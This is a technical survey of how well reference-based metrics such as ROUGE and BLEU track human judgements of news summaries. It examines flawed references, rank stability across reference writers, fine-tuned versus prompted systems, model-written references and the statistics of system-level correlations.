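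Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with a much simpler alternative to the reference, the first three sentences of the article. Their labellers rated CNN/DailyMail references at 5.54 out of 7 and the three sentences at 6.23. Length explains part of the difference, because the three sentences were about 50% longer than the reference. A statistical adjustment for length lowered their rating to 5.68, still slightly above that of the references.

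These ratings seem to contradict the PolyTope results, in which the references beat every system, including one that copied the first three sentences. This is probably partly because PolyTope penalises unnecessary content. It counted 329 such additions in the copied sentences, while raters who care mainly about coverage may welcome the same material. A few very bad references also explain part of the difference. In 20 of the 143 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues examined, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Without those 20, the references' relative score would have been about 0.5 higher, closing most of the original gap of 0.69.

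A typical CNN/DailyMail reference is therefore acceptable, and a minority are poor. Even so, the ROUGE scores are hard to reconcile with the human ratings. According to Huang, Wu and Wang, copying an article's first three sentences gets a ROUGE-1 of about 40 on this collection. A system that reproduced every reference exactly would get 100, but Stiennon's labellers would have rated its summaries no higher than the copied sentences.

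### One reference among many

Even a reference without errors is only one writer's choice of content and wording. Casola and colleagues measured how far the ranking of systems depends on that choice, using three collections with several references per text:

- SummEval has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original highlights and ten summaries by crowd workers. The researchers ranked 20 systems, 16 of them older than today's language models.
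- GUMSum has 48 texts from 12 genres, each with five summaries written to detailed guidelines. They ranked four language models.
- DUC 2004 has 489 news articles, most with four very short summaries of up to 75 characters. They ranked the same four models.

For each text, they picked one reference at random, scored all the systems against the chosen references and ranked them. They did this 100 times and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. The articles and the systems' summaries never changed, so any difference in ranking came from the references. These are the average values of tau:

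| Metric | SummEval | GUMSum | DUC 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

METEOR is an overlap metric that also counts synonyms as matches, and BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings. A tau of 0.51 means about a quarter of system pairs swap order when the references change. For BLEU on SummEval, 31% of system pairs swap order, and some pairs of BLEU rankings had a tau as low as −0.27.

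On DUC 2004, by contrast, the choice of reference hardly affected the ROUGE rankings. Casola and colleagues suspect that this is because the summaries are so short. Another possible reason is that the four models' published ROUGE-1 scores were much further apart, ranging from 37.4 to 47.7, compared with 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval. DUC 2004 also has many more texts, so chance differences between writers cancel out more fully. A lead of several points over hundreds of articles probably survives a change of reference, but the half-point leads common in published papers are much less likely to survive one on a small test set.

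The experiment overstates the random error that comes from the choice of writer. This error would be roughly a tenth as large on CNN/DailyMail's full test set, which has 11,490 articles, about 115 times as many as SummEval. The experiment also cannot detect bias from writers' habits, because it mixes those habits together by picking a different crowd worker for each article. In a real collection, the references usually come from one or two newsrooms, and the scores are biased if those newsrooms' habits suit one system better than another.

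Human summaries of the same article vary widely compared with the differences between systems that researchers want to measure. When Casola and colleagues scored SummEval's human summaries against each other, the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, while the best and worst systems differed by less than 20.

On n-gram metrics, the original CNN/DailyMail highlights scored lower against the ten crowd-written summaries than every system's output in nearly all cases. This is weak evidence of poor quality, because a low overlap score may only reflect the highlights' terse style. BLEURT, which depends less on exact wording, rated them above nearly all the older systems but below the four language models.

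Casola and colleagues also collected human ratings for GUMSum. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and chose the best and worst of the nine summaries for each text. "Consistency" means agreement with the source text. The figures for human writers are averages over the five human summaries, and the ROUGE scores use all five as references.

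| Summaries by | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance | Chosen best | Chosen worst | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% | 44.0 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% | 43.5 | 20.0 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.22 | 9% | 10% | – | – |

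These references are good. They are as consistent as Claude's summaries, and only GPT-4o's are more consistent. But overlap with them is still a poor measure of the systems' quality. GPT-4o has the highest ROUGE-1 but the lowest coherence and relevance, while Llama has the highest ROUGE-2 but the lowest consistency and the most votes for worst summary. With four models and 48 texts, this could be partly chance, and the ROUGE-2 scores differ by only 1.3 points. Still, the results show that removing errors from references is not enough to make overlap with them informative.

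### Systems that learn the references' style

Fine-tuned systems have studied thousands of references from the same collection, while prompted systems have not. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems that differ in this respect:

- BRIO, which its developers fine-tuned separately on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum
- T0, a model trained on many tasks, including both of these collections
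- GPT-3 Instruct, which as far as the researchers knew had not trained on either collection and received only an instruction to summarise in a given number of sentences

The human comparison used 100 new articles each from CNN and the BBC, published in 2022 and therefore absent from the training data. For each article, three people chose the best and the worst summary based on what they would like to see when browsing the web. The automatic scores come from 500 articles in each standard test set.

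| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-1 | CNN: BLEU | BBC: best | BBC: worst | XSum: ROUGE-1 | XSum: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.5 | 6.6 | 20% | 56% | 49.7 | 10.6 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.1 | 5.9 | 30% | 29% | 44.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 58% | 9% | 31.9 | 3.8 | 57% | 15% | 28.8 | 2.2 |

The "best" and "worst" columns show how often the majority voted each system best or worst. For the BBC articles, the automatic scores rank the three systems in the opposite order to the votes. GPT-3 scores 21 ROUGE-1 points below BRIO, a gap more than 40 times the typical lead in a published paper, but people preferred GPT-3 by a wide margin.

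The votes and the scores are for different articles, which weakens the comparison a little, although Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries of the older articles. The votes also measure general preference. The three voters unanimously chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of articles, and its summaries were longer, which may have helped it. On the BBC articles, however, voters often said they chose BRIO as worst because its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information.

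The systems' choice of words reflects their fine-tuning. In XSum references, 35.7% of the words do not occur in the article, compared with 16.7% in CNN references. BRIO's summaries followed the same pattern, with 24.6% new words for BBC articles and 12.1% for CNN articles. GPT-3's share was almost the same for both, at 16.4% and 16.3%.

BRIO was also trained on flawed data. The XSum articles lack their first sentences, so systems trained on them learn to summarise texts without an opening. When BRIO received complete BBC articles, it produced very poor output for about 30% of them, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced these outputs by hand before the vote, so BRIO's results in the table are better than they would have been otherwise.

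The Newsroom collection tests the advantage from training more directly. Of the four test sets that Goyal and colleagues scored, it was the only one T0 had not trained on.

| Test set | In T0's training data | T0's ROUGE-1 | GPT-3's ROUGE-1 | T0's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Yes | 35.1 | 31.9 | 3.2 |
| DailyMail | Yes | 43.0 | 38.7 | 4.3 |
| XSum | Yes | 44.2 | 28.8 | 15.4 |
| Newsroom | No | 25.6 | 27.4 | −1.8 |

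T0 led on all three collections it had trained on and fell behind on the fourth, Newsroom. Newsroom differs from the others in other ways too, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. But the pattern is what premise 3 rules out, a difference in score that comes from training rather than from the content of the summaries.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. They had GPT-3 Instruct summarize the same XSum articles with and without five example articles and their reference summaries in the prompt. The examples made the model hallucinate more, lowering the share of faithful summaries from 0.97 to 0.77, while coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. On CNN/DailyMail, whose references are more faithful, the share of faithful summaries barely changed, from 0.99 to 0.98.

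A score for imitation could suit someone who wants summaries in a particular house style, but not when the references come from CNN/DailyMail or XSum, because nobody chose those references as models of good summarising. Goyal and colleagues accept part of the argument for imitation. They expect that a system fine-tuned on a large set of high-quality summaries might beat GPT-3 at producing more like them.

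### When the score agrees with people

Zhang and colleagues ranked their systems by ROUGE-L and by each of the human ratings, and calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings.

| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| XSum | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Overlap scores matched human ratings better on qualities that the references had. XSum references are coherent (rated 4.13) but seldom faithful, and ROUGE-L correlated positively with coherence ratings and slightly negatively with faithfulness ratings. On CNN/DailyMail, where most references are faithful, the correlation with faithfulness was positive and moderate.

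The correlations also depended on which systems were being ranked. Even on CNN/DailyMail, the fine-tuned systems ranked too high on ROUGE-L relative to the prompted ones. Among the prompted models alone, a model that scored more than five points higher than another usually had a better human rating too. ROUGE is therefore more useful for comparing systems with the same kind of training, but a five-point margin is about ten times the typical lead in published papers.

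### What happens when ROUGE is the goal

Developers can also train a system to raise its ROUGE score directly. Huang, Wu and Wang did this for one version of ASGARD on CNN/DailyMail, with equal weight on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 40.4 to 43.1, but its ROUGE-2 fell from 18.4 to 17.6. The extra matching words evidently did not form matching pairs, so even the three overlap scores were inconsistent as measures of whether the summaries had come closer to the references.

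Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with a reward model as targets for optimisation. They trained the reward model to predict human preferences, using about 65,000 human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They then had a summariser write many versions of each summary and kept the one that scored highest, according to either ROUGE or the reward model. Selecting from more versions optimises the score more strongly.

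Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. The rate at which people preferred the selected summary to the reference peaked earlier than with the reward model, and at a much lower level. One plausible reason is that weak selection mostly rejects off-topic summaries, which are bad and also overlap little with the reference. Once the remaining summaries are all on topic, further selection favours those that happen to share the reference's phrasing.

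ROUGE also agreed with people less often as the summaries improved. When both summaries came from models trained to imitate references, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one people preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human preferences, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time.

Reward models have the same weakness in a milder form. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser too hard against an early reward model, the reward model's predictions eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. Their final reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. More human judgements can improve a learned score, but ROUGE measures the same overlap however good the systems become.

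### Better references and more of them

Defenders of overlap scoring can reply that these faults lie in particular references, and that carefully written ones would fix the metric. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiring six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each collection in about 50 words, with three writers per article. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references, and rated them higher on relevance (4.26 against 3.45).

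When Zhang and colleagues recalculated ROUGE-L for the XSum systems against the new summaries, its correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to clearly positive. This is good evidence that poor references caused the negative correlation, but it does not show that ROUGE can detect hallucinations when the references are better. The fine-tuned systems on XSum hallucinated more and also wrote most like the old references, so replacing those references removed the systems' advantage in style along with the references' errors. The loss of that advantage alone could have improved the ranking. The researchers call the test an initial study, and it covers only 50 articles.

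Good references are also expensive. The writers received $4 per article and needed 12 to 15 minutes for each. At that rate, one new reference for every article in the CNN/DailyMail test set would cost about $46,000.

New references also have their own style. The freelancers mostly reworded the article, and the passages they copied from it averaged two words, compared with 12 for GPT-3 Instruct. Yet when six people compared the two sets of summaries, they preferred each about equally often and agreed very little (an alpha of 0.07). One of the six had also written heavily reworded summaries for the study, but preferred GPT-3's more literal ones 57% of the time. The way people write summaries therefore doesn't reliably predict which ones they like to read, and a score that rewards resemblance to the freelancers' summaries would rate the two sets differently even though readers considered them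 equally good.

Casola and colleagues found that rankings in SummEval became more stable as they increased the number of references per article. But when ROUGE uses only the best-matching reference, it needs between five and ten references to be as stable as BERTScore is with one. Averaging over the references works better.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, so they also checked the correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. The correlation rose with the number of references in SummEval, whose rated summaries come from systems built between 2017 and 2019. In GUMSum, whose rated summaries come from language models, the correlation was weak or absent to begin with, and extra references made no difference or slightly lowered it. Even in SummEval, the improvement was not uniform, and the clearest exception was consistency with the article. Extra references also did not generally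 improve the ranking of whole systems when ROUGE scored each summary against its best-matching reference.

### References written by language models

People now often prefer summaries written by prompted models to the references, so a cheaper remedy is to let a model write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with two large models, Qwen1.5-72B and Llama 2 70B. The paper first tested the idea on summaries that people had already rated, taken from SummEval and the study by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives Kendall's tau between ROUGE-L and the human ratings of whole systems.

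| References | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance, XSum | Relevance, SummEval | Relevance, average | Coherence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| By Qwen | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| By Llama | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

With Qwen's references, ROUGE-L put 18% of system pairs in the wrong order of relevance, down from 28%. Most of the gain came from XSum, which had the worst original references. Those references did well only on coherence, where the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with Qwen's references and 0.37 with Llama's. Model-written references therefore improve judgements of relevance where the originals are poor, but can give worse results where the originals are good.

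Xu and colleagues did not report the correlation with faithfulness, although both sets of human ratings cover faithfulness. Their main experiment suggests the correlation may be low. They scored 21 models on 2,000 news articles with BERTScore, which had done better than ROUGE in their test, and used a separate program to check each summary against its article. Pegasus ranked 16th for similarity to the model-written references, but the program rated 99.9% of its summaries consistent with the article, the highest share of any model. The model with the highest BERTScore, a version of Llama 3.2, had 94.7%. Pegasus often copied sentences and sometimes missed key information, so its lower rank may be fair for content recovery, but the ranking was misleading as a guide to hallucination.

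The researchers acknowledge that if the reference model summarises an article badly, a system that makes the same mistake will score too well. They also worry that models might score higher against references from their own family, so they average scores over Qwen and Llama references to limit this bias. The published scores show little sign of it. Replacing Qwen's references with Llama's raised the average scores of a small Qwen model and a small Llama model by 0.9 points each.

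Averaging over two models cannot remove a style that both share. Casola and colleagues found that summaries of the same text by different language models resemble each other much more than summaries by different people do. References from such models would make the scores more stable, but would also raise the score of any summary that reads like typical model output. Prompted models would all benefit roughly equally, but they would gain an advantage over a system fine-tuned on newspaper highlights, for much the same reason that the original references favoured the fine-tuned system.

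## When two rankings of the same systems disagree

Many of the studies above rank the same systems twice, once by overlap with references and once by human judgement. How well the two rankings agree depends on the metric, which systems are compared, how much they differ in quality and how consistent the judges are. ROUGE can therefore seem a good guide to quality in one study and useless in another.

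### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau, used in several of the comparisons above, is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 12 and disagree on three, tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.60 means 80% agreement and a tau of 0 means 50%, the level expected from guessing.

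Ties need a small adjustment. When two systems have the same score on one of the measures, the pair counts for neither side, and the usual version of tau divides by

> √(pairs the first measure separates × pairs the second measure separates)

Tau depends only on order. Pearson's correlation, which some of the studies use instead, also depends on the size of the gaps.

### Summary-level and system-level correlation

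Researchers can correlate scores across individual summaries or across the averages of whole systems. The two results can differ completely, as in this invented example with three systems and two articles:

| System | Article 1: ROUGE | Article 1: people | Article 2: ROUGE | Article 2: people | Average ROUGE | Average, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 4 | 48 | 2 | 39 | 3 |
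| C | 36 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 28 | 2 |

Both averages rank A first, B second and C third, so the system-level tau is 1. The six individual summaries form 15 pairs. The two scores order seven pairs the same way and seven the opposite way, and one pair is tied, so the summary-level tau is 0.

*CHI* (2026), which proposes a new score for hallucination, explains that a high system-level correlation is enough for choosing between systems, but a program that flags individual summaries as they are written needs a high summary-level correlation. For example, a metric that is right only on average would not help a hospital catch a false statement before a doctor reads it.

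Summary-level correlations are also harder to measure. In SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries that several earlier studies used, 81.6% of the summaries have the top score for consistency with the article. Both summaries therefore have the top score in about two thirds of all pairs, and a metric has no human ranking to match in those pairs.

### Six systems on political news

Lei and Huang compared six systems that summarised sets of three political articles. Five were trained on the collection's reference summaries: NeuS (an earlier system built for the task), and LED and Llama-2, each with and without a graph of the events in the articles. The sixth, GPT-4, received only the articles and a request to summarise them.

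Two graduate students judged summaries of 50 randomly chosen sets of three articles without knowing which system had written them. They compared each summary with its three articles and answered yes or no for hallucination and for recovery of important content. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's two right-hand columns show the percentage of favourable answers, and the overlap scores come from all 307 sets in the test data. BLEU-2 uses only single words and word pairs.

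| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU-2 | No hallucination | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with graph | 45.14 | 22.30 | 21.89 | 84.21 | 87.18 |
| LED with graph | 42.96 | 20.66 | 19.09 | 85.00 | 78.95 |
| GPT-4 | 42.36 | 16.49 | 19.04 | 89.74 | 97.43 |
| Llama-2 | 42.26 | 19.25 | 19.15 | 68.42 | 74.36 |
| LED | 40.30 | 18.63 | 17.30 | 73.68 | 73.68 |
| NeuS | 39.09 | 18.93 | 16.21 | 71.79 | 68.42 |

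GPT-4 is last on ROUGE-2 and first on both human measures. These are the values of tau that follow from the table:

| Overlap score | Recovery | Recovery, without GPT-4 | No hallucination | No hallucination, without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 accounts for most of the disagreement over recovery. Among the five trained systems, ROUGE-1 gives the same order as the annotators, and the other two scores get one pair wrong. This fits the earlier finding that overlap works better when all the systems had the same kind of training.

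The overlap scores agree only weakly with human judgements of hallucination, even when GPT-4 is excluded. The clearest example is Llama-2 without the graph, which beat LED and NeuS on all three overlap scores but hallucinated in more of its summaries than either.

No overlap score could have matched both human rankings, because they put three pairs of systems in opposite orders (their agreement is only 0.60). A metric that orders one of those pairs correctly for content recovery must order it incorrectly for hallucination. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* likewise finds that metrics designed for coverage do not measure faithfulness, or vice versa.

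### Why GPT-4 is first with people and last on ROUGE-2

Lei and Huang suggest that the results differ because ROUGE and BLEU compare a summary with the reference, while the annotators compared it with the articles. This difference is real, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. To do that, the annotators would have had to judge the same summaries twice, once against the articles and once against the references. Several other things could have lowered GPT-4's ROUGE-2 score or raised its human scores.

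Wording is one reason the rankings disagree. GPT-4 trails the leader by 2.8 points on ROUGE-1 and by 5.8 on ROUGE-2, so it used many of the reference's words but rarely in the same pairs. The trained systems had also learned the format of the references. The reference for the travel-ban articles opens with a headline, "Travel Ban Reinstatement Rejected", and then gives the same news in a sentence. The summary by LED with the graph also reports the court's refusal first as a headline and then as a sentence. GPT-4's prompt contained no instruction to write a headline.

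Lei and Huang tested a style example on its own with GPT-3.5 but not with GPT-4. Adding one example set with its reference, and an instruction to mimic the style, raised GPT-3.5's ROUGE-2 from 16.25 to 16.77. A similar gain for GPT-4 would have closed about a quarter of its 2.1-point gap to the next system. A longer prompt, which also had the model reason about events before writing, raised GPT-4's ROUGE-2 to 18.67, just above LED without the graph. The annotators didn't judge those summaries, so it is unknown whether their content changed too.

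The references were also meant to be neutral, a goal that GPT-4's prompt did not mention. They come from AllSides, a website whose editors write neutral accounts of stories that partisan outlets report differently. A summary that repeats each side's claims may recover more of the articles while sharing less with a neutral reference. A program that estimates how partisan a text is gave GPT-4's summaries an average of 76 out of 100, and those of the other five systems between 28 and 39. The annotators saw a much smaller difference. They rated GPT-4 lowest on biased wording, at 80.8 compared with 81.6 for LED. GPT-4's low ROUGE-2 may therefore partly reflect a real weakness at this task.

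Summary length could explain why the two rankings disagree, because longer summaries tend to have lower precision but leave out less of the articles. Lei and Huang do not report how long the summaries were, so this explanation remains open.

Chance explains some of the differences better than others. The published percentages fit 38 to 40 judged summaries per system, not 50, so one summary changes a system's score by about 2.6 percentage points. On recovery, GPT-4 failed once in 39 summaries and Llama-2 with the graph failed five times. Two equally good systems would differ by that much about one time in five. The two untreated models, LED and Llama-2, failed ten times each, and NeuS failed 12 times. Those gaps are too large to attribute to chance, and all three systems have a higher ROUGE-2 than GPT-4. The reversal is therefore real, though its cause is uncertain.

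### How much a handful of systems can show

Six systems can be ranked in 720 ways. If one of the two rankings were random, 20 of the 720 (3%) would give a tau of 0.73 or higher, and 259 (36%) would give 0.20 or higher. The agreement between ROUGE-1 and recovery is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while the ROUGE-2 result is about what a random ranking would produce.

Tiny differences in score can also change tau a lot. Llama-2, LED with the graph and GPT-4 are within 0.11 points of each other on BLEU-2. If GPT-4 had scored 0.12 points higher, it would have passed the other two, and the tau between BLEU-2 and recovery would have risen from 0.47 to 0.73.

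With even fewer systems, a perfect correlation means little. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested metrics on Indian languages. It reports a system-level tau of 1.00 on summaries for 15 metrics and presents this as a sign of reliability. Its summary values are all 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, which fits a comparison of three systems. A random ranking of three systems would match the human ranking one time in six. Swapping one pair would lower tau from 1.00 to 0.33, which is the difference in the same table between BLEU and SacreBLEU, a version of BLEU with standardised settings.

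The correlation between overlap and faithfulness scores can change sign depending on which overlap score is used. In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) introduced the AllSides collection and used it to compare four existing systems with two they trained on it. They measured ROUGE-1 recall, BLEU and FeQA, an automatic faithfulness score based on generating questions from the summary and checking the answers against the source. Across the six systems, FeQA's tau is −0.47 with ROUGE-1 recall and 0.47 with BLEU.

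One system, a version of Pegasus trained on summaries that each covered several articles, accounts for much of this. It had the highest recall of the six, 44.4%, but the second-lowest BLEU, 6.1, and a FeQA score of only 22%. This pattern is typical of a system that writes long summaries and makes up some of the content. FeQA is imperfect, and a different question-answering score did badly in the BBC experiment by Maynez and colleagues, so the example is better evidence about recall and precision than about hallucination.

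### Wide gaps are easy to rank

Larger sets of systems reduce the role of chance, but they usually include both very good and very bad systems, which almost any metric can tell apart.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth measured the effect in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. They used two collections of CNN/DailyMail summaries, each with human scores for 100 articles. SummEval has 16 systems rated for relevance, and REALSumm has 25 systems scored with a simplified form of the Pyramid method. They first calculated tau for all pairs of systems, then only for pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, which is how much a new system typically improves on the previous best.

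| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For the close pairs, choosing the system with the higher ROUGE score was little or no better than tossing a coin. In SummEval, about a fifth of the 120 pairs were close, and a tau of 0.08 on those 24 pairs corresponds to 13 correct and 11 incorrect choices. For the other four fifths, tau must have been about 0.54, or 77% correct. The overall tau of 0.45 averages the two groups, but papers that announce a new system mostly compare close pairs, where ROUGE is less reliable.

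BERTScore, which compares word meanings, had the same weakness. Its tau on SummEval was 0.77 for all pairs and 0.42 for the closest fifth.

These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which is compatible with anything from no agreement to very good agreement. Metrics take almost no effort to run, so Deutsch, Dror and Roth reduced the uncertainty by scoring each system on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people had judged. On average, the confidence intervals became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm.

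The rest of the uncertainty comes from the human scores. When the researchers ranked the systems by human score on two random samples of 100 judged articles, the two rankings agreed with a tau of only 0.80 to 0.85. Between 7% and 10% of the system pairs changed order, probably those of nearly equal quality. Some of ROUGE's apparent errors on close pairs may therefore be errors in the human ranking.

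Two systems can be close on ROUGE and far apart in quality. In the PolyTope study by Huang and colleagues, which scored summaries by their errors, Bottom-Up had a ROUGE-1 of 41.19 and SummaRuNNer had 41.11, but their PolyTope scores were 67.99 and 85.43. Bottom-Up's summaries contained 72 hallucinations and 287 omissions, while SummaRuNNer, which copies whole sentences, had no hallucinations and 193 omissions.

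Deutsch, Dror and Roth still see some value in small gains. Since the correlation over all pairs is positive, a long series of improvements in ROUGE probably leads to better systems, even if many individual steps are not real improvements. This reasoning depends on later systems differing from earlier ones in the same ways as the systems in the collections differed from each other. The systems in the collections had all been published by 2020, before prompted language models became common.

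### What one very bad system does to a correlation

The PolyTope study compared ten systems on 150 articles. The Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and the PolyTope score was 0.78 for systems and 0.40 for individual summaries. The figures were 0.73 and 0.32 for ROUGE-2, and 0.52 and 0.32 for ROUGE-L. Huang and colleagues concluded that ROUGE is useful for ranking systems but relatively weak at judging a single summary.

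The Pearson correlation of 0.78 depends heavily on one system, an early neural network that could not copy words from the article. Its ROUGE-1 was 31.87 and its PolyTope score was 36.61, while every other system had a PolyTope score of at least 67. Pearson's correlation multiplies each system's distance from the average on one measure by its distance on the other, so a system this far from the rest has a large influence on the result, whereas tau gives it the same weight as each of the other nine.

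The published table also lists each kind of error, so ROUGE-1 can be compared separately with omissions and with hallucinations. In the calculation below, systems with fewer errors rank higher.

| ROUGE-1 compared with | All ten systems | Without the weakest system |
|---|---|---|
| PolyTope score, Pearson | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| PolyTope score, tau | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Omissions, tau | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Hallucinations, tau | 0.26 | 0.06 |

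Without the weakest system, ROUGE-1 still agrees fairly well with the number of omissions but has almost no relation to the number of hallucinations. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the reference, so a summary that contains more of the reference's content tends to score higher. This makes its agreement with omissions plausible when the references cover the right material, as most do in this collection. The weak relation to hallucinations is partly due to the four systems that copied sentences, which had no hallucinations but had ROUGE-1 scores ranging from 33.8 to 42.7.

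### Different criteria, different correlations

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had experts rate 16 neural systems and a program that copied the first three sentences of each article. Three people who had written about summarisation rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- coherence, how well the sentences fit together
- consistency, whether the article supports the summary's facts
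- fluency, the quality of individual sentences
- relevance, the selection of important content

The researchers scored each summary against 11 references and calculated the system-level tau for many metrics. They also included simple properties of the summaries, such as the average length of the passages copied from the article.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
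| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Length of summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The high correlations with consistency seem to contradict the argument that overlap with a reference can't detect hallucination. ROUGE-3 had a tau of 0.71, so it put 85% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts. Fabbri and colleagues did not expect this, and think it may be because most of the systems copied much of their text from the source.

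The bottom row of the table supports that explanation. The length of copied passages is measured without the reference, yet its tau with consistency is 0.65, higher than that of ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. A system that copies long passages seldom invents anything, and in this collection it also shares long runs of words with the references. Consistent systems could therefore score well on ROUGE-3 because they copy. This link would not hold for systems that reword the article faithfully.

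The consistency ranking also depends on small differences. Twelve of the 17 sets of summaries had average ratings between 4.82 and 4.99, and only two averaged below 4.

BLEU's tau with consistency was 0.07, much lower than that of the first three ROUGE versions. This may be partly because BLEU relies on precision, which gives no credit for extra matching content, and the longer summaries in this set tended to be more consistent. BERTScore's tau with consistency was similarly split, at 0.66 for its recall version and −0.19 for its precision version.

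BLEU does not always do worse than ROUGE, however. *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) compared the two on summaries from DUC, the early government evaluations. According to later papers, BLEU correlated strongly with the human assessments, and the best versions of ROUGE were not the ones researchers usually recommended. Graham also criticised the field for not testing whether differences between metrics were statistically significant. Such tests are especially important when comparing 192 versions, because part of the best version's lead on one set of systems will be due to luck.

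### Noise in the human scores

Random errors by judges normally pull a correlation towards zero. For Pearson's correlation, the size of the effect is

> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric's scores × reliability of the human scores)

where reliability is the correlation one would get between two independent measurements of the same thing. If human scores have a reliability of 0.64, even a perfect metric can't be expected to correlate with them at more than 0.80.

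In the PolyTope study, agreement between annotators on 20 documents was 0.86. If that is the reliability of the human scores, a metric's correlation with them can reach at most about 0.93. Correcting for this limit would raise ROUGE-1's summary-level correlation only from 0.40 to 0.43, so inconsistent annotation explains little of the gap between ROUGE and the human scores in that study.

It may explain much more of an earlier result. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to rate 13 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on the same four criteria as SummEval. With one reference, the Pearson correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was at most 0.08 on any criterion. When the researchers compared rankings of the systems, tau was between 0.27 and 0.31 for all the systems and between 0.42 and 0.49 for the extractive ones alone.

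These 13 systems had very similar ROUGE-1 scores on the full test set, ranging from 39.5 to 41.6. That is a spread of about two points, compared with more than 11 in the PolyTope study. The results of Deutsch, Dror and Roth suggest that the correlation would be low for systems this close, regardless of the quality of the ratings.

The human ratings may be unreliable too. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowd workers rate the same summaries, and the correlation between the two groups' ratings was close to 0. One summary was accurate but repetitive, with the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The crowd workers had apparently noticed that something was wrong and marked the summary down on every criterion. Even a metric that perfectly separated hallucination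 from clumsy writing would have agreed poorly with such ratings.

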